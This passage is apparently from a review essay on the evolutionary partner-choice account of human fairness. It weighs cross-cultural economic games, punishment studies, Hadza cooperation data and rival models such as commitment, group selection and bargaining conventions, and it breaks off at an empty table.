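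The best-known differences come from a project by Joseph Henrich and colleagues, who had people in 15 small-scale societies play economic games. In Lamalera, Indonesia, where people hunt whales together, 63 percent of proposers in the ultimatum game offered exactly half, and most of the others offered more. The average offer was 58 percent of the total. The Tsimane of Bolivia, who produce most of their food in individual gardens and cooperate little outside the family, made low offers.

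After a whale hunt on Lamalera, a designated person divides the animal into set parts for the harpooner, the crew, the sailmaker and others. The sum in the game was worth about ten days' wages, and Henrich and colleagues suggest that dividing it may have felt like dividing a whale. Baumard and colleagues infer that Lamalera proposers saw the money as joint property, while Tsimane proposers saw it as their own. Both groups could then have been fair by the same standard, since people don't owe a stranger half of what belongs to them, such as food from their own garden.

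The explanation is plausible, but if the offers are the only evidence of how people saw the money, the theory is hard to refute. Any high offer would count as fair sharing of joint property, and any low offer as fair use of private property. Researchers need another way to find out, or to change, what players think the game is about.

Carolyn Lesorogol ran two versions of the dictator game among the Samburu, herders in Kenya. In the ordinary version, players gave 41.3 percent on average. When Lesorogol asked players to imagine that the money was a goat they were slaughtering at home, and that the other player had arrived as they were dividing the meat, they gave only 19.3 percent. In later interviews, people described a share of about 20 percent as appropriate in several everyday situations. Most women, for instance, said they would give a friend who asked for sugar about 200 grams out of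 a kilogram. Both versions of the game took place in the same society, so a difference in values between societies cannot explain the gap.

But people may have been following a local custom, which does not have to be fair, as the anthropologist Michael Alvard argues in another commentary. In the fishing village in Dominica where Alvard works, the crew deduct the price of the fuel from their earnings, then give one share each to the owner of the boat, the owner of the motor and every crew member. Nobody will fish with a person who ignores this rule. Alvard thinks people may choose partners who follow the same rule as they do, whether or not it rewards contributions accurately. That would still be partner choice, but it could sustain many different rules, so some other process, such as competition between groups, would have to explain which ones spread.

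Cappelen and Tungodden's experiments come closer to testing the universal claim, because all the participants had the same correct information about where the earnings came from. They still disagreed about what was fair. They may have seen the game as different kinds of venture, but that explanation could fit almost any result unless researchers measure how people see the game before they divide the money.

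Studies of young children are a stronger test of the theory, because they could easily have contradicted it. Older research in developmental psychology suggested that children do not think about proportional shares before the age of six, and in some theories, ideas of merit come from markets, states and world religions. Baumard and colleagues cite experiments in which three-year-olds gave more to a character who had contributed more to a joint product. Turkana children in northern Kenya did the same. But Almås and colleagues found in 2010 that many children still divide equally at the start of adolescence and become less egalitarian later. Baumard and colleagues attribute this to a growing understanding that people differ in talent, so they again explain a difference in behaviour by a difference in beliefs.

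### When do people owe help?

If helping works like mutual insurance, people should feel obliged to hold a door for someone two metres away but not for someone ten metres away. They should also feel less obliged when more people can share the duty. If one of ten friends needs help, each of the other nine owes a ninth of it, so people should feel that they owe more to a small circle of friends than to their fellow citizens.

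These examples match ordinary judgments, but they were familiar before the theory existed. The experimental evidence mainly concerns a related point, that people treat help differently from an investment. In a trust game, one player sends money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second player can send some back. Usually, the more the first player sends, the more comes back. Lee Cronk ran a version of this game with Maasai in Kenya, with both players starting with the same amount. He introduced it to some of them as an *osotua* game. *Osotua* is a long-term relationship in which partners give each other what they genuinely need when asked.

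When the word was used, the first players sent less and expected less back, and the more they sent, the less the second players returned. Baumard and colleagues explain that an investor is entitled to a share of the proceeds, whereas someone who receives help owes only similar help in the future. Neither player was in need, so there was little reason to send much. This fits the insurance idea well, but a direct test of the prediction would have to vary how much good the money would do and how much the giver would lose, and Cronk varied neither.

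The psychologists Margaret Clark and Erica Boothby object that people do not have a single moral strategy. In what they call exchange relationships, people repay what they receive, so it is wrong not to pay a grocer for an orange. In communal relationships, people respond to each other's needs without keeping accounts, so a child who gets an orange from a parent need not pay. Baumard and colleagues answer that even close friends weigh benefits against burdens. Someone in the hospital may resent a friend who never made the thirty-minute drive to visit, and people lose patience with a friend who asks for help with new software for the third time in a week.

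That is a reasonable description of friendship but a less convincing one of families, about which Baumard and colleagues disagree. André and Baumard are inclined to think that fairness can account for all moral norms, including those about caring for relatives. Sperber is more inclined to say that some strong norms are not moral in this sense, because they come from other evolved dispositions, such as the tendency to favour one's own children. On Sperber's view, fewer cases can count for or against the prediction about help, which makes it easier to test.

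### Should punishment restore balance or deter?

Suppose two thieves each steal goods worth 100 coins. One uses a method that leads to capture half the time, and the other uses one that leads to capture one time in ten. To make theft unprofitable, the total penalty would have to be more than 200 coins for the first method and more than 1,000 for the second. But the thieves gain the same amount and their victims lose the same amount, so people who want to restore a fair balance should demand the same penalty from both.

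In 2013, Baumard and colleagues thought there were too few large cross-cultural studies to show which of these concerns matters more to people. Léo Fitouchi and Manvir Singh have since tested for both in four experiments, reported in *Retributive Sentiments Track Both Deterrent and Compensatory Concerns in a Small-Scale Society* (2026). The participants were 74 Mentawai, who grow crops on an Indonesian island and have no central political authority, and 600 people in the United States. Participants wanted offenders to repay victims in the same currency as their loss. They also wanted harsher punishment when the victim had suffered more, even if the offender had gained no more. Both findings fit the idea of restoring balance.

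But participants also wanted offenders to pay something on top of compensation, and more if they were repeat offenders or had done harm on purpose. The need for compensation cannot explain why a repeat thief should pay more, since a second theft leaves its victim no worse off than a first. Deterrence is a better explanation, because someone who has offended again evidently needs a stronger reason to stop. Fitouchi and Singh conclude that concerns about compensation and deterrence are entangled, and that punishment serves to make cooperation between the two parties beneficial again. The 2013 article contrasted restoring balance with deterrence more sharply than people seem to do.

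Intentions were already a difficulty for the theory. Florian Cova and colleagues argued in a commentary that if anger exists to restore fairness, it should depend mainly on how much harm someone has done. In Cova's own study, people were angrier at someone who had meant harm but caused none than at someone who had meant well but caused a disaster. Baumard and colleagues reply that anger, which many animals have, serves to deter attacks and is not really a moral emotion, whereas outrage is a response to injustice. But Cova and colleagues also cite an experiment in which moral outrage itself varied with the offender's intention.

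Distinguishing compensation from an extra penalty offers a better solution. An accident still leaves a loss that somebody has to make good, while a deliberate attack also shows that the attacker is dangerous. This would help to explain why, as *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (2021) observes, a victim's family in many societies can demand compensation for an injury or death whether or not the offender intended it. However, some of these societies also allow revenge for accidental killings, which looks more like an extra penalty than compensation.

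Baumard and colleagues also make predictions about who punishes. They expect victims to retaliate, and others to join in when it takes little effort or when an institution pays them to. They do not expect humans to have evolved an instinct for punishing people who have wronged somebody else. In *Evidence for third-party mediation but not punishment in Mentawai justice*, Singh and Garfield examined 444 transgressions and found none that an uninvolved person had punished directly. Most victims demanded payment, and nearly a fifth of the transgressions led to no payment. In *Punitive justice serves to restore reciprocal cooperation in three small-scale societies*, Fitouchi and Singh (2023) report that third parties punished 6.6 percent of offences among the Kiowa of North America. Payments there more often served to satisfy the victim without harming the offender too much for the two to reconcile.

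*Norm violations and punishments across human societies* (2023) describes a study of 333 customary court cases among the Enga of Papua New Guinea, in which third parties were more involved than in the Mentawai cases and often played an important part. Their main function was still to restore relationships, so these cases fit the theory's view of what punishment is for.

Laboratory experiments show that some people will pay to punish even when they cannot deter anyone. Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, let participants impose a punishment that the offender would never find out about. Both victims and people who had only observed the offence used it frequently. A hidden punishment cannot warn future partners, which is the purpose Baumard and colleagues had suggested for punishment in some games. Participants may have wanted to restore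 balance, or simply to hurt someone who had behaved badly. Deterrence could still be the evolutionary reason for the desire to punish, since people can want revenge without thinking about what it achieves.

A 2007 experiment by Dawes and colleagues provides more specific evidence for the wish to restore balance. A computer gave each member of a group of four a random sum of money, so nobody had done anything wrong. Players could then pay one unit to reduce or raise another player's income by three. The groups changed after every round, so no one could build a reputation. 68 percent of players paid at least once to reduce somebody's income, and 74 percent paid at least once to raise somebody's. Most reductions went to players with above-average sums, and most increases went to those with below-average sums. In a later study by the same team, the people who reduced lucky players' incomes the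 most also tended to spend the most on punishing those who contributed little to a common fund.

In another kind of game, however, people sometimes punish those who contribute most. Herrmann and colleagues (2008) ran a game with 16 groups of participants around the world in which players could contribute to a common fund and then pay to fine each other. In some places, players fined generous contributors as much as stingy ones. Baumard and colleagues suggest that people who thought a small contribution was fair felt that the generous players were unjustly blaming them. They point out that players fined generous contributors more after others had fined them, but simple revenge would produce the same pattern. If a sense of fairness can explain fines for giving too little as well as too much, researchers need separate evidence of what the players considered fair.

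### Do the four parts go together in individuals?

If one evolved disposition lies behind these judgments, people who care strongly about proportional shares might also care more than others about proportional punishment and help. In *Free to choose*, Lin and Bates (2022) developed a questionnaire to measure these three concerns. They added a fourth motive, the wish to choose one's own partners and to protect that freedom. Across two studies, 902 participants rated how much they agreed with statements about all four.

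The first study, with 400 participants, started with 41 statements. Lin and Bates used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of statements to which people tend to give similar answers. They set it to find four groups and kept the 15 statements that fitted best. The same four groups fitted the answers of 502 new participants in the second study, and people who scored high on one group tended to score high on the others. When 303 of the original participants answered the questions again five months later, their new scores were similar to their old ones, with a correlation of 0.72.

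The four predicted factors appeared twice, but the way Lin and Bates wrote the statements made this fairly likely. They took some of the wording from the 2013 article, including the sentence "Those who have contributed more should receive more." All four statements about helping mention holding a door, which might itself lead people to answer them alike. One of the three statements about punishment is that ten years in jail is not enough for murder, and someone could agree with it out of harshness rather than concern for proportion. Answers to the statements about choosing partners were only loosely related, with a reliability of 0.53, where 1 is perfect. The participants were mostly British, and more than 90 percent were white, so the studies cannot show that the pattern is universal.

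People who scored high on the new scale were less in favour of dividing a hunting catch equally when contributions differed, though the correlations were weak (0.13 to 0.26). They also supported redistribution of wealth less, even after Lin and Bates controlled for compassion, envy and self-interest. Compassion predicted people's views on redistribution much better than the new scale did. Lin and Bates did not separately measure whether people attribute wealth to luck or to effort, which is how Baumard and colleagues explain disagreements about redistribution. The result leaves open whether opponents of redistribution care more about proportional shares or just have a different view of how people become rich.

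One of Lin and Bates's preregistered predictions failed. They expected people with high scores to be less utilitarian, meaning less inclined to judge actions by their total effect on everyone's welfare. But the scores were unrelated to how far people thought they should care about everyone equally. Lin and Bates now say the theory never implied a negative relationship, only that the two should be independent.

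That is a reasonable correction, but independence does not explain another of the second study's findings. People with high scores were somewhat more willing to accept harming an innocent person to help several others. Lin and Bates trace this to the statements about sharing and punishment, and suggest that some people may think force is justified to keep shares and punishments proportional. According to Baumard and colleagues, people avoid partners who would sacrifice them for the greater good, so those who approve of such sacrifices should not score higher on a scale that measures what makes a good partner.

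## Did early humans live in the conditions the account requires?

The partner-choice models produce fair shares only under certain conditions. People need many potential partners and must be able to change partners without losing much. They also need to know how potential partners have treated others, and that behavior must be consistent enough for the knowledge to be useful. People's alternatives must be roughly equal, because otherwise shares follow supply and demand. Bones and stone tools reveal little about these conditions, so researchers mostly study recent hunter-gatherers.

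### Joining and leaving camps

Many foragers deal with quarrels by moving away. Baumard and colleagues cite the anthropologist James Woodburn, who found that the Hadza of northern Tanzania constantly join and leave camps. Moving is so easy for them that one party to a dispute often leaves without admitting there is a dispute. Asen Balikci reported that Inuit who disliked others in their band might build an igloo at the far end of the camp or move to another settlement.

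More recent counts are consistent with Woodburn's description. Hadza camps have about 20 to 30 adults and children, usually from two or three unrelated families. People change camps about six times a year on average, according to *Status does not predict stress among Hadza hunter-gatherer men*, and they readily give their opinions of foragers in other camps. *Evidence against the "anomalous-is-bad" stereotype in Hadza hunter gatherers* reports that each person interacts with about a fifth of the foraging population in a year. Only about 300 Hadza still live mainly by foraging, so a fifth is roughly 60 people, far fewer than the 500 in the simulations of proportional shares.

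Christoph von Fürer-Haimendorf reported that among the Chenchu in India, a selfish or aggressive man could escape the trouble he had caused by joining another group, but he usually had only two or three to choose from. If he became notorious, they might all refuse to keep him for long. Baumard and colleagues take this as evidence that the fear of exclusion can make people behave well. But a person who is treated badly also has only two or three groups to choose from, and in the models, weak individuals get nearly half only if they can keep refusing bad offers until a better partner comes along.

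The Hadza have fairly equal alternatives in one respect, since they have no formal ranks and adults largely make their own decisions. They differ in skill, but the models allow for this by predicting larger shares for more productive partners.

### Sharing by merit and by need

Some foragers divide a catch according to what each person contributed. When the Efe of central Africa hunt in groups, the hunter who shoots the first arrow gets 36 percent of the meat by weight on average. The owner of the dog that chased the animal gets 21 percent, and the hunter who shoots the second arrow gets 9 percent. Baumard and colleagues cite these figures, from a 1991 study by Robert Bailey, as evidence of proportional sharing. The figures show that a person's share depends on their part in the hunt. But the shares are proportional only if the first arrow contributes four times as much as the second, which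 would have to be measured separately.

A second division often follows the first. Hunters take their shares home and then give meat to their neighbours, this time according to need. The Hiwi of South America, for example, give the largest shares of game to families with dependent children, smaller ones to families without children, and the smallest to single people. Baumard and colleagues interpret the second division as mutual insurance. Suppose a camp has ten families, each with a hunter who has a one in ten chance of making a kill on any given day. A family that eats only its own hunter's meat will have meat on about one day in ten. If all ten families share, they will have meat on about 65 percent of days, though less of it at a time.

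This would help explain why foragers share meat more widely than the simulations of proportional shares predict. It also fits the observation that they often divide plant foods by merit, because the amount a person gathers depends more on work and less on luck.

But people may also share because others press them to. Washington State University's *Study tests notions of sharing among hunter-gatherers* describes how Kristopher Smith, Duncan Stibbard Hawkes and colleagues tested this with a new version of the dictator game. Each Hadza participant had more or fewer tokens than a campmate and could give some away or take some of the campmate's. Each token was worth a banana chip. Of those who had more, 41 percent gave some away, but 30 percent took more. Of those who had fewer, 59 percent took some.

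In Baylor University's *Hunter-Gatherer 'Egalitarianism' Is More Complicated Than We Thought*, Stibbard Hawkes explains that equality often depends on people who argue, demand shares and insult those who have too much. This is closer to partner control than to partner choice. Taking tokens from someone can restore equality only if that person has more than the taker. Participants with more experience of markets and farming accepted unequal outcomes slightly more readily. In Spokane Public Radio's *Are people wired to be greedy or generous?* (2026), Smith calls it ironic that this leads to more inequality, because such people are unwilling to take when they have less.

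### Do the Hadza choose generous campmates?

If people choose partners for their generosity, generous people should tend to end up together. In *Hadza Hunter-Gatherers And The Evolution Of Human Cooperation*, Kristopher Smith (2019) looked for this pattern in 56 camps that researchers visited in four different years between 2010 and 2016. They gave each adult four straws of honey, and each adult privately decided how many to put into a common box. The researchers added three straws for every one in the box and divided the total equally among the players. In a camp with ten players, a person who put in one straw would get back 0.4 of a straw from it, while the players together would get four.

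In every year of the study, people in the same camp gave more similar amounts than would be expected by chance. But people who gave a lot in one study year were no more likely to live with other generous people in the next. On average, only 21.9 percent of a person's campmates from one study year still lived with that person in the next. How much people gave in one year also did not predict how much they gave in the next. Their giving depended much more on their current campmates. A person gave about half a straw more for each extra straw their campmates gave on average. Science News' *The way hunter-gatherers share food shows how cooperation evolved* reports that people who moved gave close to the average of their new camp.

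The published version of this research, Smith's *Hunter-Gatherers Maintain Assortativity in Cooperation despite High Levels of Residential Change*, concludes that the results are inconsistent with models that assume stable cooperative and selfish types, including partner-choice models. The results are weaker evidence against an account of fair shares, because the game measures how much people contribute, not how they divide what they produce. The study years were also one to three years apart, and people who change camps every two months could benefit from a partner who is reliable for a single season. But according to the partner-choice account, selection favoured a lasting concern for fairness that affects people's decisions even in private. Private decisions about honey are a reasonable place to look for such a concern, and Smith found no sign that it lasted.

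Choosers also need to agree, at least roughly, on who is generous. In 2016, 92 people in 12 camps ranked photographs of their campmates. They had similar ideas about how much generosity and hard work contribute to good character, but they disagreed about which campmates were generous or honest. They agreed more about who worked hard and who hunted well.

They also ranked their campmates by how much they would like to live with them in future. For the largest of these camps, Smith estimated how many places higher the best man on each trait would rank than the worst.

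| Trait | Difference in places | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting ability | 2.4 | 0.4 to 4.2 |
| Generosity | 1.6 | −0.3 to 3.0 |
| Hard work | 0.8 | −1.0 to 2.6 |
| Honesty | 0.8 | −1.1 to 2.3 |

Hunting ability seemed to matter most, but the ranges overlap so much that the order is uncertain. Smith and Apicella (2020), in *Partner choice in human evolution*, added rankings from 2019, bringing the total to 156 people in 17 camps, and found that generosity now counted for more than foraging skill. There were hints that people who had been to school, had a job or lived in a village cared more about generosity than others did.

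Smith, Mabulla and Apicella suggest a reason in *Hadza hunter–gatherers with greater exposure to other cultures share more*. In a camp with strict sharing rules, everyone has to share, so there is little to gain from looking for a generous partner. Outside the camp, people meet others who are stingy and learn to be careful. A sensible chooser would behave this way, so the explanation fits the general idea of partner choice. But it also implies that the strong preference for generous partners in Western experiments may come partly from living in a modern economy, which would make that preference weak evidence about human ancestors.

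For partner choice to shape human nature, popular partners must also have left more descendants. Smith found no connection between being a preferred campmate and having more living children. But the analysis covered only 93 people, and an advantage too small to detect in a sample that size could still have had a large effect over thousands of generations.

### From living foragers to ancestors

Smith points out that the Hadza are at or near the median for known foragers in diet, number of births and death rates. But the foragers whom anthropologists have studied may not be typical of those who lived before farming. The Hadza live near farmers and herders, and *Controversies and Unfinished Business in Hadza Demography* describes how these neighbours encroached on Hadza land and how tourists began arriving in about 1995. Woodburn began work there in 1959, so the older descriptions predate tourism.

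Frequent movement does not always go with more cooperation, even among living foragers. Daniel Smith, Mark Dyble and colleagues (2016), in *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation*, found more reciprocal sharing among the Agta of the Philippines in camps whose membership changed less. People who expect to stay together have more reason to return favours, much as people in Barclay's model have more reason to privately help a partner who is hard to replace.

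Some foragers did not live in small mobile camps. On the northwest coast of North America, peoples such as the Tlingit and Haida lived largely on salmon and other seafood. They had permanent winter villages, hereditary nobles and slaves. Kin groups owned the best fishing places, so someone who left a group would have lost access to its fish, and slaves could not leave. This fits the models, which predict unequal shares where people have poor alternatives. But it also means that foraging does not by itself create the conditions for fairness. Nobody knows how many early humans lived this way, but the more who did, the weaker the selection for fairness would have been.

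### Why don't apes have a human sense of fairness?

Like humans, chimpanzees choose their partners. In *From partner choice to equity* (2013), a commentary on the 2013 article, the psychologist Felix Warneken notes that they prefer skilful collaborators to clumsy ones, and partners who chose them before to partners who ignored them. There is little or no evidence that they return favours one by one, as in tit-for-tat. Similarly, children prefer cooperative individuals in the first few years of life, but they do not adjust how much they give according to what a partner gave them until they are about three and a half.

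Warneken thinks this supports the importance of partner choice. But if apes also look for good partners, partner choice alone cannot explain why only humans developed a full moral sense.

Baumard and colleagues reply that fair outcomes do not require a sense of fairness. If a species cooperates only to hunt one kind of prey, its members can choose partners by how they hunt and share that prey, so selection need only produce a habit of sharing it in a certain way. Humans cooperate in many ways, often new ones, and no list of habits could cover them all. People therefore have to judge a potential partner's general character from behaviour, conversation and gossip, which favours those who try to be fair in any situation. If this is right, other animals that cooperate in many ways might have something like a sense of fairness, and Baumard and colleagues mention dolphins as a possibility. The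 explanation is plausible, but researchers would have to compare many species to test it, and few if any cooperate in as many ways as humans do.

Warneken suggests that humans combine fairness with concern for other people's welfare. Partner choice might explain why people reward merit, but people often set merit aside to help someone in need. Older children do this more than younger ones, who tend to focus on equal shares or on who did the work. The most difficult cases for the partner-choice account involve strangers who cannot cooperate at all, and so have nothing to offer a partner.

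Baumard and colleagues answer that mutual insurance covers need as well. Almost everyone starts life as a helpless child, becomes an adult who can help others, and perhaps needs help again in old age. This works for people who will one day contribute or have already done so. It works less well for a stranger with a lifelong disability, because healthy people already know they will not need the same help. People who help such a stranger may be acting out of sympathy, which Baumard and colleagues do not regard as a moral emotion in itself, since it can also lead people to favour their friends unfairly. Their theory therefore does not fully explain a form of help that many people consider central to morality.

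### When there is nothing better to do

Apes may also have fewer opportunities to cooperate to choose from. An animal looking for a mate, or a fish looking for a cleaner fish, only has to find a partner, but hunters also need prey. *Nothing better to do?* (Ecoffet, Bredeche and André, 2021) simulates what happens when such opportunities are scarce.

In their model, individuals move between patches of resources and decide how much effort to invest where they are. An individual that invests *x*, with partners who invest *y* on average, earns

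*F* × (5*x* + 5*y* − ½*x*²).

*F* depends on how many individuals are in the patch. It is 1 for two individuals, about 0.61 for three, and about 0.14 for four. Two partners earn 37.5 each if both invest 5, and 50 each if both invest 10. But if one invests 5 and the other invests 10, the first earns 62.5 and the second earns 25. Without partner choice, everyone therefore ends up investing 5.

Ecoffet and colleagues simulated 100 individuals over 1,500 generations. Individuals could inspect every patch, including how many others were there and how much they invested, and go wherever they liked. They could not change their own investment in response to a partner's, which ruled out partner control. Higher investment evolved only when there were at least 50 patches, enough for everyone to work in pairs. With fewer patches, each one already had too many individuals, so attracting another partner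 would only make things worse.

More potential partners can therefore make partner choice less effective. With 20 patches, cooperation evolved only when there were between about 2 and 40 individuals. Something similar may happen among lions. Lionesses often hunt in groups larger than the best size, so they may have no reason to attract more hunters with generous shares.

Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that human intelligence changed this situation. People can dig up tubers, collect honey and hunt many kinds of animal, so they have more possible joint projects on the same land than other species do. People who could choose between projects would then have had to compete for partners. Skills that evolved for finding food could therefore have led to more cooperation, even if they had nothing to do with social life at first.

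Like the honey game, the model concerns contributions rather than shares, so it supports only part of the account. In the model, cooperation did not evolve when the best number of individuals on a patch was three or more, because each individual had too little effect on how attractive the patch was to others. Human hunting parties are often larger than two, so unless people could judge and choose each member separately, something else must have kept the members cooperating.

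## Can other theories explain fairness as well?

Most rivals to the partner-choice account began as attempts to explain the ultimatum game. *Evolution and the ultimatum game* (Schank and Miller, 2026) combines results from several large reviews of experiments. Proposers offer 41.5 percent of the money on average, and half is the most common offer. The lowest offer responders will accept is 27 percent on average, and they refuse about 16 percent of offers. A theory has to explain both why responders refuse offers and why proposers offer so much more than the average responder would accept.

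Debove and colleagues also judge theories of fairness by whether they can produce proportional shares as well as equal ones. The 2017 simulations of partner choice produced both, but Debove and colleagues argue that the rival models explain only equal division.

### A reputation for refusing

In 2000, Martin Nowak, Karen Page and Karl Sigmund proposed that refusing low offers benefits the responder because others hear about it. In their simulation, each individual has a usual offer and a minimum it will accept. Proposers sometimes know what a responder has accepted before, and they offer that amount if it is less than their usual offer.

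Suppose a responder meets ten proposers who each have 100 units to divide. Nine usually offer 40 and one always offers 10. Three of the nine know the lowest offer the responder will accept. If the responder accepts anything, those three also offer 10, and the responder collects 280 units in total. A responder known to refuse anything below 40 loses 10 units by refusing the one low offer, but collects 360 in total because that reputation leads the three informed proposers to offer 40.

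Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in a paper also titled *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, call this "commitment" and connect it with Robert Frank's theory of the emotions. In their improved model, proposers know a responder's minimum with a fixed probability, which need not be high, and their willingness to meet that minimum can also evolve. Even a modest advantage for responders with high minimums can move the whole population to a state where proposers do best by making sizeable offers to responders whose minimums they don't know.

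Experiments on refusals fit this theory. Akdeniz and van Veelen cite studies in which refusals depended on whether a person or a computer had proposed the split, and on what other splits the proposer could have chosen. People who simply disliked unequal outcomes would refuse the same splits in every case. There is also evidence that people can use cues to predict, with some success, who will refuse, even without knowing anyone's history.

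The theory has more trouble explaining why people would settle on half. In the 2000 model, an individual's offer and minimum together cannot exceed the whole sum. If everyone offers what everyone else demands, this rule makes half the highest offer. Akdeniz and van Veelen drop the rule, and in their version responders have the advantage when proposers always know their minimums. They think there are good reasons why offers would not rise above half in reality, but their model does not include those reasons.

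Commitment alone does not produce proportional shares either. Someone who did a third of the work could insist on two thirds of the proceeds just as stubbornly as someone who did two thirds. The better worker has a stronger position only if they could work with somebody else, and adding that option makes the model one of partner choice.

### Mistakes that cost little

Another explanation is that proposers lose more by offering too little than responders lose by refusing a low offer. A responder who refuses €1 out of €10 loses €1. A proposer who offers €1 when the responder would have accepted €2 loses €8. If chance keeps producing a few responders who refuse low offers, selection removes them slowly because they lose little, and meanwhile proposers do better to offer more. John Gale and colleagues built a model of this kind in 1995, as did David Rand and colleagues in 2013.

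Akdeniz and van Veelen found that the high offers in both models came mostly from how the models handle mutation. In the 2013 model, 100 individuals play the game with one another, and the more successful tend to have more offspring. A mutant gets a new offer and a new minimum, each drawn at random between nothing and the whole sum. These average half the sum, so when the population's offers are low, mutants usually raise them. When Akdeniz and van Veelen instead let a mutant's offer and minimum differ from its parent's by at most ten percentage points, offers and minimums fell considerably.

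Weakening selection can raise offers again, but this explains little. With no selection, the average offer would be half simply because half is the middle of the range. Weak selection also gives the wrong pattern of variation. At any one time, nearly everyone in the simulated population makes the same offer, but over time that offer drifts across the whole range. In experiments, offers vary much more within a society, and less between societies, than the simulation predicts.

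The minimum offers that people set are even harder for these models to explain. If refusing never benefits anyone, a minimum of zero should be the most common, and each higher minimum should be rarer than the one below it. Akdeniz and van Veelen pooled data from eight studies and found more minimums between 25 and 50 percent of the money than below 25 percent. They also considered whether people might be selfish but prone to error. Such people would accept an offer of nothing about half the time, since neither choice would gain them anything. Real responders accept it significantly less often, and they refuse a range of low but positive offers more than half the time.

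Noise may still affect how people play, but these results make it a poor explanation of why they refuse. It also does poorly on the equity test, because random mutation pulls shares towards the middle of the range no matter who did the work.

### Small groups and the time between births

Schank and Miller agree that weak selection and frequent mutation cannot explain the data. Their own model adds groups that split when they grow too large and a minimum time between births, both features of human life. At every step, each agent plays the ultimatum game with another member of its group. An agent can reproduce once it has waited long enough and collected enough resources.

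In one version, agents earn 5 units per game on average if nobody refuses, and a birth requires 750 units and a wait of 150 games. An agent that earns 10 percent more has 750 units after 137 games but must still wait another 13, while an agent that earns 10 percent less needs 167 games. Keeping more for oneself therefore brings little benefit, and refusals can delay births for both players. Groups waste less and have more offspring when their members offer comfortably more than others demand.

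| | Average offer | Gap between average offer and average minimum |
|---|---|---|
| People in experiments | 41.5% | 14 points |
| Simulated groups, with a minimum time between births | about 40% or more | 16 to 20 points |
| Simulated groups, without it | about 30% | 6 to 9 points |
| One large population without groups | about 20% | about 9 points |

The simulations with groups and birth intervals also roughly match how offers and minimums vary between people. The results hardly changed when up to half of the young moved to other groups, which suggests that kinship within groups matters little here.

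The results depend on how many resources a birth requires. In the main simulations, a birth requires exactly what an agent earns during the minimum wait if nobody refuses. When the wait was long, offers fell to about the level of groups without birth intervals if births required 8 to 10 percent more, and offers in the largest groups often fell to about 20 percent if births required at least 4 percent less. In the smallest groups, one combination of a long wait and a 6 percent surplus raised offers to 87 percent. Schank and Miller reply that birth intervals would themselves evolve to match the available resources, which is plausible, but they have not yet modelled it.

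The model also seems to conflict with the conclusion that refusing must bring some benefit. Schank and Miller mainly explain why offers rise above minimums, and say less about why the minimums stay as high as they do. They may stay high because, when nearly everyone offers 40 percent, a responder who insists on at least 25 percent rarely has to refuse an offer, so selection hardly acts on that minimum. Tracking how often refusals helped or harmed an agent's reproduction would test this explanation.

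Chimpanzees also live in groups and go several years between births, so these two conditions cannot by themselves explain why humans developed a much stronger sense of fairness. On the equity test, the model does not explain why anyone would insist on proportional shares, because nobody in it works for the resources. Groups that respected proportional shares would waste less, but only if people already insisted on them.

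### Customs that help a group

Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson, Herbert Gintis, Ernst Fehr and Joseph Henrich are among the researchers who emphasise cultural group selection. In this theory, groups with useful customs grow or are copied by their neighbours, while groups with harmful customs decline. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) explain in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* that conformity and shared norms can make the members of a group more alike in behaviour than in genes, which makes selection between groups more effective.

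Punishment helps to keep such customs going. Suppose that punishing an offender means losing 1 unit. Someone who punishes ten offenders loses 10 units, but once offending has stopped, people who are willing to punish lose nothing. Boyd and colleagues argued in 2003 that this makes punishment easier for group selection to preserve than ordinary generosity, which requires just as much sacrifice when everyone is generous. People pay to punish in anonymous experiments, although the small-scale societies described earlier show little direct punishment by outsiders.

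Differences between societies are probably the best evidence for the theory. In 2010, Henrich and colleagues reported that people made fairer offers where they bought more of their food and where they followed a world religion. People in larger communities were more willing to punish. We would expect these results if norms of fairness towards strangers had spread along with large societies. But people who trade more also have more partners to choose from, so the link with markets fits partner choice too.

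It is less clear how fairness in the ultimatum game would help a group. Ten dollars is worth the same to the group however two members divide it, but if one refuses the offer, the group gets nothing. A group would therefore earn the most if its members accepted any offer. For this reason, Akdeniz and van Veelen reject group selection as an explanation of fairness in this game. A defender of group selection could answer that the norm evolved for joint work, where people who feel cheated stop contributing, and that people still follow it in the laboratory.

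The same answer could let the theory pass the equity test. A group that rewards work may get more work from its members and so outgrow groups that do not. But equal sharing might win where success depends mostly on luck, and a fixed custom might win where people would otherwise quarrel over who did what. Cultural group selection is compatible with proportional shares, but it does not predict them without a model of how each rule affects the group.

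### Conventions about who gets what

Some theorists see fair shares as conventions, like driving on the left. The usual model is the Nash demand game, in which two people each name the share they want without knowing what the other will ask for. If the demands add up to no more than the total, both get what they asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing. In *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996), the philosopher Brian Skyrms simulated populations playing this game, in which more successful demands became more common. More starting points led to everyone demanding half than to any other stable outcome. Two people who each want half can always agree, whereas two who each demand more than half get nothing.

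In *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, Torsell asks whether selection could also favour people who care about equality. One type of player cares only about its own share. The other type subtracts a quarter of the difference between the two shares from its own, so 7.5 units are worth only 6.25 to it if its partner gets 2.5. Two players meet for fifty rounds, and in each round they can demand 2.5, 5 or 7.5 of 10 units. They start with random expectations about each other and learn from what the other demands. Their number of offspring depends on the units they collect, regardless of how they value them.

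| Player | Units earned with a selfish partner | Units earned with a fair-minded partner |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 228 | 223 |
| Fair-minded | 236 | 234 |

Fair-minded players earn more with either kind of partner, so their type takes over the population. Two fair-minded players waste fewer units than two selfish players because they reach a lasting agreement after about three rounds instead of about six. When a fair-minded and a selfish player fail to settle on equal shares, the selfish one gives in more often. A fair-minded player will accept a small share only if it is almost certain that the other will demand a large one.

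This shows how a concern for fairness could benefit people who cannot choose their partners. The advantage almost disappears when the unequal demands are 4 and 6, and Torsell notes that other games or types of player might change the result. The model also does not address contributions. Someone who dislikes every difference in income would object to paying the better worker more, so this preference would explain equality but not equity.

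In *Inequality and inequity in the emergence of conventions*, Cochran and O'Connor (2019) apply something close to the equity test to bargaining conventions. In their model, two people first decide how much work to do. If they do enough between them, they produce 10 units, and each then demands 4, 5 or 6. The population has two groups, such as men and women, with identical abilities and preferences. People can treat members of the other group differently from their own, and they imitate the more successful members of their own group. Cochran and O'Connor ran the model from millions of random starting points, first with demands that ignored the partner's work and then with demands that could depend on it.

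| Convention between the two groups | Proportional? | Demands ignore work | Demands can depend on work |
|---|---|---|---|
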